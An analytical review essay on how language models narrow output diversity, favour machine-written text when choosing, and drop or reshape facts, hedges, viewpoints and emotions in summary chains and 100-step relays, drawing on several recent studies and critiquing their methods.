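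The evidence that the range of opinions narrows is stronger than the evidence about whose views survive. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the base version of Olmo 3, an open model, with its finished versions on PRISM, a set of prompts that covers contested topics. The base version has only learned to predict text. In the version that reasons before it answers, variety of meaning was 78 percent lower than in the base version. Its answers still contradicted one another fairly often, which could reflect a real range of positions or just inconsistency. In the version that answers directly, the positions converged too.

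Survey-style audits, which ask a model opinion questions and match its answers to a group of people, have a related problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when tuned models had to choose evenly among options, more than 94 percent of calls produced the same one. A model that can describe a 60 to 40 split in public opinion might still give the majority's answer nearly every time, so a view held by 40 percent of people would almost disappear from its output.

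A model's default answer is not always a majority view. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), models had to pick among equivalent options. Nearly all picked the positively framed one, and when given "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", they leaned towards "Maybe".

### Where the excess comes from

A model is first trained to predict text, so whatever is frequent in its training data tends to be frequent in its output. If the model learned these frequencies exactly and sampled from them faithfully, it would reproduce them unchanged, but two later steps can exaggerate them.

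Decoding turns the model's probabilities into words. A setting called temperature (T) raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. If "river" has a probability of 60 percent and "thief" 40 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 69 and 31 percent. Another common setting, top-p, drops the least likely words.

The other is preference tuning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they like familiar text better even when it is no more useful. They write a rater's score for an answer as its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Tuning usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best possible tuned model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

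(base probability)^γ × e^(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, the second factor cancels out and only the power γ remains, which acts like a low temperature built into the model. With γ = 3, a split of 60 to 40 becomes 77 to 23. A weaker penalty makes γ larger. Ferbach and colleagues showed that repeated retraining on users' favorites amounts to tuning with an ever weaker penalty, so if those users have a typicality bias, each round would sharpen the output further.

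*Verbalized Sampling* tests for typicality bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters gave higher marks for helpfulness to the answers that a base model found more probable, with α estimated at 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. The effect is clear, but some of it may reflect a preference for well-organized, fluent writing, which is also easier to predict and isn't captured by a correctness score.

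Of the three causes, decoding seems to be the least important. Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, although they also used top-p. When they tried a method designed for variety at a temperature of 2, 61 percent of answer pairs still scored above 0.8. In the test of even choices, the favored option sometimes led by more than 14 units of log-probability, which means odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature would reduce those odds only to about 1,100 to one.

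Frequency in the data from the first training stage does not explain the lighthouses or the rhymes. Hamilton and Mimno searched the published training data of the Olmo 3 model family. The name Elara, which appeared in 13 percent of the machine stories, occurred about once per million words in web fiction. Heuser found that poems in training data rhymed no more than poems outside it. He also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 that share a first stage. When they completed postwar poems, the base version rhymed about 10 percent of the time and the tuned version about 60 percent.

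Most of the excess in these cases arises during tuning, but typicality bias can't explain all of it. That bias strengthens outputs that were already likely in the base model, so it explains the river metaphor, which was presumably common to begin with, much better than it explains the name Elara. Hamilton and Mimno traced the 11 words to 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's tuning data. The words appeared in 3 percent of the stories used for fine-tuning on example answers, 8 percent of those used for preference tuning and 11 percent of those used for the final stage, reinforcement learning. Much of the remaining fiction featured copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that tuning steers models away from such material, which leaves stories about lighthouse keepers as the safest available. They didn't test this by retraining a model without those 3,053 stories.

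Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety was lost at each stage, using 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. All three kinds of Olmo 3 in the table start from the same base model.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning on example answers | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
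| Skips the first two stages | – | – | – | 93% |

In the reasoning version, nearly all the loss of variety came before preference tuning began. Its example answers came from two other AI models, while the direct version learned from a wider range of sources. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes work by Liu as finding that fine-tuning preserves variety and preference tuning destroys it, which seems to conflict with this result. The loss probably depends on how varied the data are at each stage. The reasoning version learned its narrow range from other models' text, so some of the sameness in single outputs already comes from how a model was trained.

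Tuning reduces variety partly by removing wrong answers, which is no loss. On one set of programming problems, a large part of the decline came from there being fewer kinds of mistakes. In creative writing, which has no wrong answers to remove, variety fell by 63 percent, while an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models on some datasets give answers that are more varied than the data they should match.

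### When models do the choosing

Models also select, as when they shortlist products, rank search results or grade other models' answers. If they favor some kinds of text, those kinds will reach more readers, whatever share of the available text they make up.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested this with consumer products, scientific papers and movies. For each item they had a human-written description and a machine-written one, and they asked a model which of the two items to buy or recommend. Both descriptions were of the same item, so only the presentation differed. They ran every comparison twice with the order reversed, because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what. These are the results for descriptions written by GPT-4:

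| Item | Models chose the machine-written pitch | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Movies | 70% | 58% |

Models might prefer machine-written pitches because those pitches are better, which is why the comparison with people matters. People also preferred them for papers and movies, but less strongly than the models did. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the gap between models and people was smaller for products (66 percent for models, 29 percent for people) and papers (60 and 49 percent), and there was no gap for movies.

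Such a preference could shift what people see. Suppose a quarter of product descriptions are machine-written, and a shopping assistant compares two products at random and recommends one. If it picks the machine-written description in 89 percent of mixed pairs, machine-written descriptions make up 40 percent of its recommendations. If the recommended products are compared again in the same way, the share rises to 58 percent. Human shoppers who chose as the research assistants did would reduce the share from 25 percent to 20 in the first round. Sellers who use a model to write their descriptions would gain, which would give others a reason to do the same.

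Real products differ in price and quality, but Laurito and colleagues did not test whether wording would outweigh such differences. Nor did they test long ranked lists, pitches that a person wrote and a model polished, or any model newer than those available in 2024. The human baseline came from only about six people per type of item. In the movie test, the models wrote their summaries from only the title and year, so these may have differed from the human versions in plot details as well as in wording. A preference for machine wording also doesn't favor any particular idea directly, but it would amplify whatever ideas appear more often in machine-written text, such as lighthouses.

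The cause of this preference is unknown. Marin-Llobet and colleagues think training data are unlikely to explain it. But developers now train models on a lot of machine-written text, and a model that scores familiar text highly would favor such writing, just as human raters favor clichés because they are familiar.

Model judges influence later models more directly when developers use them instead of human raters for preference tuning. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of automatic judges. The judges agreed with people less when people considered the answers about equally good. Some of that drop is a statistical artifact, because correlations shrink when items are nearly tied. Still, a judge that consistently ranks one answer first among several that people like equally will push the next model towards that answer.

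### What better prompts can restore

A natural objection to these audits is that they measure lazy prompting, since most used short, bare requests. Schaeffer and colleagues raise this objection against Jiang and colleagues, who had tested a different sampling method but no different prompts, and had concluded that training needed to change. Schaeffer's group tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on 15 models and 12 topics. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the classifiable answers to about 35 percent. But the number of distinct ideas, counted so that rare ideas carry little weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be chance.

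Models give more varied answers when asked for several at once. The method in *Verbalized Sampling* is to request, say, five jokes along with the probability of each. In creative writing this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The probabilities may contribute little to this gain. Human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.8 out of 4 for single requests, 2.9 for a plain list of five and 3.0 for a list with probabilities. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse.

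Other instructions often failed. Xu and colleagues tried 20 phrasings of their instruction to write a story and found that the wording barely changed how unusual the plots were, though a more interesting opening did help. Heuser's models often rhymed when told not to. In StereoTales, encouraging diverse and inclusive characters did not reduce harmful associations, but forbidding stereotypes did. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix the problem alone, but the only such change they tested was switching off the model's reasoning. They did not test requests for several different ideas.

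Prompting can therefore recover a good deal of variety, at least where the model still has alternatives to offer. This matters less for recirculation than it might seem, because the outputs that recirculate are the ones people request, and someone who wants one bedtime story has little reason to ask for five with probabilities. A chatbot company could add such instructions to every user's prompts automatically. Until it does, most users will read the default answers, and each will see only one or two of them, so the first story about Elias and his lighthouse can seem quite original.

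## Short retelling chains: human content biases and their counterparts in ChatGPT

When someone asks a chatbot to shorten a news story and forwards the result, the next reader doesn't see the facts the model dropped. Psychologists have studied this kind of loss in people for about a century by having them retell stories in transmission chains. In 2023, two researchers gave ChatGPT material from five of these human experiments, and it tended to keep the same kinds of content that people do.

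### What people keep

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett popularized the method in his 1932 book *Remembering*. His best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale unfamiliar in style to his English participants, who found it strange. As Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) recount in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, the tale became shorter and easier to follow as it passed along the chain. One participant turned the ghosts into a tribe named "Ghosts". Later participants changed the tale little once it had settled into a conventional form, which Sperber would call an attractor.

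Later researchers used chains to compare kinds of content. In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) had 92 chains of four people retell a story with good, bad and ambiguous events. The bad events survived better than the good ones. People also interpreted the ambiguous events more negatively with each retelling, according to a summary by Cognition and Culture.

*Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022) reviews the evidence for other biases. In a 2006 experiment by Alex Mesoudi and colleagues, people passed on more information about social interactions than about the physical world or a person acting alone. They passed on no more of the gossip about an affair than of a dull account of someone asking for directions. In a 2018 experiment by Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer, participants choosing which statements about a product to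 pass on favored warnings of danger.

The results for stereotypes are less simple. Yoshihisa Kashima found in 2000 that details contradicting a stereotype survived better in the early steps of a chain, while details that fit it survived better over the chain as a whole. A later experiment found a preference for stereotypes only when participants believed they were communicating with somebody. People may remember surprising details but leave them out because familiar ones are easier to communicate.

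People also remember some counterintuitive ideas well. These ideas violate basic assumptions about what kind of thing something is, such as a ghost that walks through a wall. A list with a few such ideas among many ordinary ones is easier to recall than a list full of them. In some studies, the advantage appeared only when the counterintuitive idea helped the story hold together.

These biases do not hold in every setting. Stubbersfield describes one experiment in which negative content had an advantage only when the listener was absent. In another, people preferred to pass positive stories to strangers and negative ones to friends. Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019), in *Social transmission favours the 'morally good' over the 'merely arousing'*, found that morally good content had an advantage in retelling chains, which a general preference for bad news would not predict.

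### Retelling a story and sharing it

Most of these experiments require people to remember a story and retell it in writing. Online, people can share a story with one click, without remembering or even understanding it. *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) compared retelling with sharing, using the same three short stories for both. Each story had a neutral version and a version with one detail changed to make it negative, threatening or disgusting. In the disgust story, a hospital outbreak spread either by touch or through contaminated feces in the toilets.

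For the retelling test, 1,080 people in Britain formed 360 chains of three. More information survived from the negative and threatening versions than from their neutral counterparts, but disgust made no reliable difference. Another 1,200 people said whether they would share the original stories. Half were asked about sharing anonymously on a large site such as Reddit, and half about sharing with friends. The negative version did better than the neutral one in both settings. The threatening version had no reliable advantage in either, and anonymous sharers slightly preferred the neutral outbreak story to the disgusting one.

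These were stated intentions, and people wanted to share only 27 percent of the time anonymously and 18 percent of the time with friends. The disgust comparison may also be a poor test, since both versions described a dangerous infection. An earlier American experiment found that disgusting stories did better in both retelling and sharing. Still, the result for threats suggests that a bias found in retelling does not necessarily affect what people repost.

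A chatbot that summarizes a text has the text available, like the sharers, so it doesn't need to remember it. But it also has to produce a new version and leave something out, as the retellers did.

### The same stories given to ChatGPT

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested the version of ChatGPT available on January 9, 2023. They preregistered their predictions and planned analysis for all five experiments. In four of them, they asked ChatGPT to summarize a story, making it shorter and omitting information if necessary. They then repeated the request twice more, each time giving it the previous summary. They ran five of these three-step chains for each story and checked which statements from the original survived. A second coder, who did not know the predictions, repeated the scoring.

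The table gives an example from each experiment and the coefficient, which measures the size of the bias. The flight story produced two results. All six results were statistically significant.

| Story | Content that people favor | Comparison | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple's dinner party | The wife prepares the meal (stereotypical) | She goes out drinking with friends | 0.058 |
| A flight abroad | The next passenger has a nasty cold (negative) | The airline moves her to business class | 0.117 |
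| The same flight | A man taking an old woman's bag becomes a thief | He is helping her, or it remains unclear | 0.183 |
| A student's life | She has an affair with her professor (social) | She oversleeps; the weather is dry | 0.321 |
| Reports on three products | Running shoes can cause sprained ankles (threat) | The maker analyzes how the buyer runs | 0.523 |
| Two creation myths | A man's chin hairs turn into spiders (biologically counterintuitive) | Moral, rational and other content | 0.076 |

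Each coefficient is a difference between two proportions, averaged over the steps and chains. The 0.117 for the flight story means that the share of events that survived was 11.7 percentage points higher for negative events than for positive ones. The story has eight of each, so ChatGPT kept about one more negative event than positive. The dinner-party story has about 20 stereotypical statements, so 5.8 points is about one statement. In the student's story, 32.1 points is nine out of 28 social statements.

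The same coefficient can mean more amplification in a shorter summary. Suppose half of a story's events are negative and half are positive, and a summary keeps 80 percent of the negative events and 68.3 percent of the positive ones. Negative events then make up 54 percent of the summary. If a much shorter summary keeps 25 percent and 13.3 percent, the gap is still 11.7 percentage points, but negative events make up 65 percent of the summary.

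### Why the coefficients are hard to compare

The largest coefficient comes from an experiment with a different design. Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT a product report and eight statements: two warnings of danger, two milder complaints and four neutral facts. They told it a friend wanted to buy the product and asked which seven statements were most important for making a good decision. ChatGPT then had to choose six of those seven, and so on down to three.

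This procedure keeps an average of five statements per round. Among the statements that posed no threat, the milder complaints had a 7-point advantage over the neutral facts. Together with the 0.523 for threats, these numbers imply that ChatGPT kept both warnings in essentially every round, along with about 55 percent of the complaints and 48 percent of the neutral facts. However, anyone advising a friend about running shoes should mention the sprained ankles first. The result shows that ChatGPT gave threats priority when asked for useful advice, which is weaker evidence that it would exaggerate threats when summarizing a news story.

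Another problem with the student's story is that it combines the affair, the request for directions, the missed lecture and the weather. The original human experiment used a separate chain for each. Acerbi and Stubbersfield's combined version starts with the weather and ends with the affair and a pregnancy. A competent summary would keep the affair because it is the most eventful part, and its position at the end may also have helped.

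Several of the ambiguous details about the flight also sound negative in ordinary English. The traveler is "surprised by the condition of the toilet", which few readers would take as praise. ChatGPT may read such phrases negatively partly because people usually mean them that way.

The myths come from *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, 2021). Participants listened to a recording, spent about five minutes on a distracting game and then retold the story once, so the human results do not come from a chain. Berl and colleagues found that social, negative, biologically counterintuitive and survival-related content each influenced recall more than the prestige of the speaker's accent did. Acerbi and Stubbersfield put survival-related content in the comparison group, so their test does not fully match the human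 finding.

A more general limitation is that most of the biases were tested on one story. Running it five times shows that ChatGPT treats that story consistently, but provides little evidence about how it treats other stories. If the negative events on the flight mattered more to the plot than the positive ones, five more runs would reproduce the same gap. Acerbi and Stubbersfield recommend testing each bias on several stories.

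The experiments also do not show whether ChatGPT's biases were stronger than people's, because the original studies used different analyses. Acerbi and Stubbersfield warn that models could magnify human tendencies. But if a person would have kept the same details, having ChatGPT write the summary instead would not change the balance of what readers see. A model whose bias is no stronger than a person's could still change that balance by summarizing texts that people would otherwise have read in full.

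### Where the model's preferences come from

People may pay attention to threats and gossip because doing so helped their ancestors survive. Acerbi and Stubbersfield propose that a language model, which has no such history, picks up these biases from its training data. In their account, people have long chosen which stories to repeat, so the writing that survives already contains a lot of the content they favor, and a model trained on it reproduces the pattern. Derex and colleagues take the ChatGPT results as a sign that the biases found in laboratories also operate in real-world culture.

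This account is plausible, but the experiments did not examine any training data. Preference tuning could also have produced the biases. OpenAI had already used human feedback to tune the version that Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested, although they present such tuning as something that set the later GPT-4 apart. The people who rated ChatGPT's answers may have preferred more dramatic summaries. Comparing a base model with its tuned version, as Heuser did for rhyme, could distinguish between the two explanations.

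ChatGPT also differed from the human pattern in two ways. It kept gossip much better than ordinary social information, which accounts for most of the large social coefficient. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that it may favor emotional or negative social content in particular. It also favored stereotypical details from the first step, whereas Kashima's participants at first retained the details that broke the stereotype better. They may have done so because surprising details are easier to remember, which would not help a model that has the whole text available.

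Most of the change happened in the first summary, which was enough to produce the biases, and the next two added little. Acerbi and Stubbersfield report the same pattern in the matching human experiments. Both results differ from the mathematical models in which a small bias compounds with every round. A story that is already short needs few changes when ChatGPT is asked to shorten it again. Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out that requests to make a story funnier or adapt it for a new audience might keep changing it.

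### Invention and emotional tone

Counting which original statements survive misses anything a reteller adds. Breithaupt and colleagues also looked at additions, using 116 short stories crowdworkers wrote to be happy or sad to different degrees. In an earlier experiment, 348 other people had retold these stories in chains of three. Breithaupt and colleagues gave the same stories and instructions to ChatGPT, again an early version, using a separate account for each retelling.

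ChatGPT shortened each story sharply in its first retelling and then changed little except individual words. People kept changing the story throughout, with about 55 to 60 percent of the concepts in each retelling new compared with the previous version.

One story describes a lonely, sick man whose wife is often away caring for their grandchild. He tries to talk politics with his neighbors, who pretend to have work to do. All three of ChatGPT's versions describe a lonely older man whose neighbors decline to talk because of work, so a reader can't tell that the neighbors were pretending. In the human chain, the grandchild becomes ill, the neighbors drop out of the story, and the last reteller adds a new motive for the wife, who stays away because she and her husband fight about politics.

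Breithaupt and colleagues describe the human changes as creativity, but some look like mistakes. The first person's version of this story is barely coherent, and the second person seems to have guessed at what it meant. The human participants also wrote from memory, after reading for as little as 40 seconds, while ChatGPT could draw on the text in its instructions. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the two kinds of retelling differ in practice than of which reteller is more inventive.

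The practical difference still matters for recirculation. People make different mistakes and additions, so a story retold by many people can develop into many versions, whereas one retold repeatedly by ChatGPT quickly settles into a single version that keeps any misunderstanding from the first summary.

The wording also changed in a consistent direction. ChatGPT used more nouns and adjectives than people did, fewer verbs, and less than half as many negations such as "not". Its retellings also shifted toward words that people learn at a later age on average, while in human retellings that average stayed about the same.

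Despite all these changes, the stories did not become noticeably happier or sadder in either the human or the ChatGPT chains, based on hundreds of people's ratings of each version. The human result agrees with Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke's *Emotional Valence of Narratives Is Preserved Across Multiple Retellings*, which drew on 19,086 retellings by 12,840 people.

This seems to conflict with the finding that negative events survive better. Breithaupt and colleagues suggest that retellers may keep negative details while adding other material that restores the overall tone. A simpler explanation is that the stories differed. The flight story mixed good and bad events, so a reteller had to choose between them. Breithaupt's stories were each meant to have one main mood, and a version that kept the gist would usually keep the mood. If so, a negativity bias would affect mixed material most, such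 as a report that lists both the benefits and the side effects of a drug. The stable ratings are still evidence against the broader idea that retelling makes every story darker.

### Later tests

Both studies describe a chatbot that is now nearly four years old. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Acerbi and Stubbersfield's five experiments on newer models, and they were still presenting the original results at a conference in July 2025. They had expected most of the biases to persist in later models, reasoning that developers would see little harm in a preference for gossip or bad news and so would not train it away.

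It is also unclear how the instructions affect the results. Acerbi and Stubbersfield used only one summarizing prompt and noted that small changes in its wording could matter. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) varied the instructions in a different telephone game, which passed 20 texts along chains of 15 copies of a later version of GPT-3.5. The copies were told to be as accurate as possible, to be as inaccurate as possible, or simply to relay the message. Using the same variations with the flight and dinner-party stories would show whether the biases depend on how people ask for a summary.

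The closest later test is by Perez and colleagues, who ran 50-step chains with six models. However, they scored whole texts on properties such as positivity and did not track which events survived. Their paper also lists positivity among the biases that Acerbi and Stubbersfield found, but that earlier study found a bias towards negative events. The longer chains in *Lost Before Translation* (2026) drifted towards hope, so the direction of the bias may have changed since then.

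## Hundred-step relays: which facts, doubts, arguments and emotions survive

The drift towards hope in *Lost Before Translation* appeared in a relay of 100 steps, much longer than the three-step chains usual in human experiments. Bijean Ghafouri and Emilio Ferrara gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share "the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". At each following step, a fresh copy of the model, with no memory of earlier steps, received the previous output and the same instruction. After the 100 steps, the model was asked to pass the message on to a human reader. The researchers ran 100 separate chains for each condition, using different texts to test facts, certainty, viewpoints, arguments and emotions. For each of these five topics, about 200 people read and rated either original texts or relayed ones.

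### A library story after 100 steps

Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details from an invented 195-word news story. In the story, the city of Riverside will spend $4.7 million to renovate three libraries, after a 6–3 council vote. Library Director Susan Park calls this a turning point for public education. Councilman Robert Tran says the timeline is unrealistic and costs will probably rise, citing a parks project that went 40 percent over budget. After 100 steps, the message was about 50 words long and kept an average of 8.8 details, or 34 percent. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. After that, the message stayed roughly the same size, although every copy of the model was still asked for only the important parts.

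Riverside survived in every chain and the City Council in half of them. Dates survived 35 percent of the time and the vote count 30 percent. Half of the percentages, durations, quotes and hedges such as "likely to increase" disappeared within one to three steps. Because the whole message shrank, any detail that survived in more than 34 percent of chains made up a larger share of what remained. Riverside's share nearly tripled, from one detail in 26 to about one in nine.

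This ranking may not apply to other stories. In this article, three of the most durable categories contain only one detail each: places (Riverside), organizations (the City Council) and sums of money ($4.7 million). A story that mentioned six towns would probably lose some of them.

Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that hedges disappear faster than the claims they qualify, which would turn guesses into facts. Their counts don't support this well, because the story's claims and hedges both had a half-life of one step. The relayed version they showed to readers is more informative. It leaves out Tran and states that the project "faces significant risks", including a high probability of delays and potential budget overruns of up to 40 percent. One politician's opinion is now presented as a fact about the project, and a figure from an old parks project is applied to the libraries. Readers can still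 see doubt in the text, but they can't tell whose it was. The model also made up a year, saying the work starts in January 2024 when the original gave only the month. These changes don't fit Ghafouri and Ferrara's description of the process as compression without substitution.

People who read the original answered 81 percent of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42 percent for people who read the relayed version. The 81 percent equals 3.24 correct answers out of 4, but a table in the paper gives 3.49. That number is probably in the wrong row, since the text gives it as the same group's average on another measure.

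Readers of the relayed version got the cost and the level of public support, which it still contained, right 78 and 88 percent of the time, so the lower score doesn't mean that relayed text is harder to remember. Their version didn't mention the 35 new jobs, and readers who correctly answered that the number wasn't given received no credit. Only 1 percent named Tran as the person who had doubted the timeline, far fewer than if they had guessed at random among the three names offered. Most presumably picked Mayor Elena Vasquez, the only person their version mentioned. If so, losing the source of a claim led readers to attribute it to the wrong person.

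### Certainty moves to the middle

To test what happens to certainty, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from one that called the link speculative to one that called it "mathematical fact". On a 0-to-10 assertiveness scale, the originals scored from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten averaged close to 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest had shrunk from 4.8 points to 0.6. By Perez and colleagues' measure, this attractor has a strength of about 0.9 out of 1.

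The three most assertive texts lost 2.3 points on average, while the two most hedged gained 1.7. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarizes a finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models prioritize sounding helpful and decisive over expressing uncertainty. That could explain the change in the hedged texts, but not why the assertive ones became more cautious.

All ten texts were about sweeteners, so 4.4 might be the model's default for any subject or a sensible level of confidence about this one. Chains about something well established, such as the link between smoking and cancer, would help distinguish these explanations. If they also ended near 4.4, the relay would be making a settled fact sound open to debate.

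Readers found the relayed versions of both a hedged and an assertive text more credible than the originals. Trust in the assertive text rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. Ghafouri and Ferrara worry that relaying makes text seem more authoritative than it should. But the assertive original was exaggerated, calling its claims irrefutable and "beyond question". Its relayed version is a single plain sentence about people using sweeteners to cut calories and manage their weight, and readers were right to trust it more. A fairer test would have compared relayed texts with a moderately worded original.

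The hedged text shows the problem better. The original mentioned only "scattered observations" and speculated that people's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". In the relayed version, "recent research suggests" that people typically make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day, a pattern the original never mentioned. Readers' willingness to share the text nevertheless rose from 3.2 to 4.2 out of 7.

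Vague appeals to authority may survive better than specific ones. Susan Park's quote disappears from one story, while an unnamed body of research appears in another. *Memory Contagion* (2026) suggests that phrases such as "studies show" survive AI summaries because they are closely tied to the main claims. Its evidence that these phrases also become more concentrated is preliminary and comes from a single run.

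### Viewpoints become a framework

Another text described three views on how freely organizations should use personal data, attributed each to some people, and ended with the point that every approach has costs. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, and the share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off had fallen from 100 to 59 percent. Words typical of frameworks, such as "pillars" and "dimensions", rose from 3.4 to 5.9 per 100 words. Instructional phrases such as "it is important to" nearly tripled.

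The relayed version that readers saw is a numbered list of three trade-offs, one of them between "operational capability" and "risk mitigation". It still covers the benefits of data, the risks and the question of trust, but no longer presents them as views that anyone holds. The figure of 0.91 may therefore exaggerate the loss. A view counted as present only if the text kept at least two of its keywords, and a short text can express an idea without them.

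The averages also hide large differences between chains. A model judge rated each text from 1 to 5 on how much it resembled a framework, and the average rose from 1.3 to 3.3. The final standard deviation was 1.88, nearly the largest possible with that average, so most texts must have scored close to 1 or 5. The advocacy ratings had a similar pattern, with an average of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 1.46. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that advocacy stayed low throughout, but a minority of texts probably became strongly prescriptive.

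Readers rated the relayed version less fair to multiple perspectives (4.9 out of 7, down from 5.9) and felt they understood the issue less well. They were no more likely to think the issue had a single correct answer.

### Do persuasive arguments survive better?

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested competing arguments on two political questions: whether to allow apartment buildings in single-family neighborhoods, and whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each text had one strong and one weak argument on each side. For housing, the strong arguments were affordability and neighborhood character, and the weak ones were carbon emissions and local control. They based these labels on earlier research into which considerations come to people's minds, then had a language model confirm them.

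The researchers listed eight keywords for each argument and counted how many remained after 100 steps. Strong arguments kept 25% of their keywords on average, and weak ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against the proposals kept about the same share, 19% and 20%. When each argument was relayed alone, the strong ones had almost no advantage. The paper concludes that relaying filters arguments by quality rather than ideology, especially when they compete for space.

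However, the keyword lists alone could produce much of this gap. The relayed text about the speaker describes a "four-pillar framework" of free expression, educational value, physical safety and institutional reputation, naming each argument once and giving no reasons for any of them. But the two strong arguments, "free expression" and "physical safety", match two keywords each, while the two weak ones match one each. "Free expression" counts twice because the list includes both "free expression" and "expression". The strong arguments therefore score 0.25 and the weak ones 0.125, a gap of 0.125 even though the text treats all four equally. The average gap for this question was 0.133. The housing lists have a similar problem, since "neighborhood character" also counts twice.

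The order of the arguments is another possible cause, because the strong ones always came first and third. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that the position of content in a text affects whether an AI summary features it. But an advantage for whatever comes first can't be the whole explanation, because physical safety, in third place, did slightly better than free expression.

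The evidence that competition hurts weak arguments more than strong ones is also thin. Weak arguments lost 15 percentage points when they had to share a text and strong ones lost 3, but with only eight arguments, the difference was not statistically significant. Persuasive arguments may still have an advantage. The relayed text shows more clearly that all four arguments lost their reasoning and became labels.

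Readers noticed the loss, and their rating of how fairly the text presented both sides fell from 6.5 to 4.5 out of 7. They also became less confident in their own position, but their support for hosting the speaker did not change reliably.

### Emotions and the last step

To test emotions, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five social media posts about leaving a job after five years and moving to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion. A model judge identified the main emotion at various points in the chain. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the judge identified the original emotion.

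| Original emotion | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After the step for a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety and anger survived 100 steps between machines, but often disappeared in the one step addressed to a person. After that step, the judge classified 55 percent of the anxious posts and 37 percent of the angry ones as hopeful. Disgust mostly disappeared within ten steps. By the hundredth step, it had become hope in 61 percent of chains and anxiety in 33 percent.

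The judge had to choose one of the five emotions and couldn't answer "neutral". If a post has lost its insults and only reports that someone is starting a new job in Seattle, hope is the natural choice. Some of the hope may therefore just be a lack of other emotions. Separate ratings, though from the same judge, suggest that the texts did become more hopeful. On a scale from 0 to 5, hope rose over the 100 steps from almost nothing to 1.5 in the angry posts and from 1.4 to nearly 3 in the disgusted posts.

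The judge also rated overall tone from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). The anxious posts started at 1.2 and reached 5.1 after the step for a human reader. The paper's tables give different scores for the point just before that step, 2.05 and 2.55 for the anxious posts and 4.09 and 4.93 for the disgusted ones, but the posts become less negative in both versions. This change is more than a general movement away from the ends of the scale, where scores can only move inward, because the joyful and hopeful posts started at the top and fell by no more than a quarter of a point.

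But in another set of chains, which used five versions of the job announcement ranging from a flat statement to excited shouting in capitals, all five became less positive. The loudest fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point intensity scale. The second loudest, whose author was thrilled but also "kind of terrified", ended slightly negative. Pure joy seems to survive better than excitement mixed with fear.

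Relayed text can also still name an emotion but sound less genuine. The shouting post began "I'M SHAKING" and described happy tears. In the relayed version, "the user" feels "a mix of high excitement and significant anxiety". Readers rated the original 6.0 out of 7 for genuineness and the relayed version 4.7.

The flat post changed more strangely, growing from 37 words to about 60. In the original, its author was moving to Seattle, and March 15 was the last day at the old job. In the relayed version, March 15 is the first day of the new job, and the user is in the "Immersion" phase of onboarding and needs an apartment near the light rail. When the message had little to cut, this chain added details that sounded useful.

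### Other models and other instructions

Each of these tests used only one model and one relay instruction, and most used a single topic. As with the ChatGPT experiments, repeated runs of one story can't show how the model treats other stories. Ghafouri and Ferrara expect the general patterns to hold for models with similar training, but they did not test any other models.

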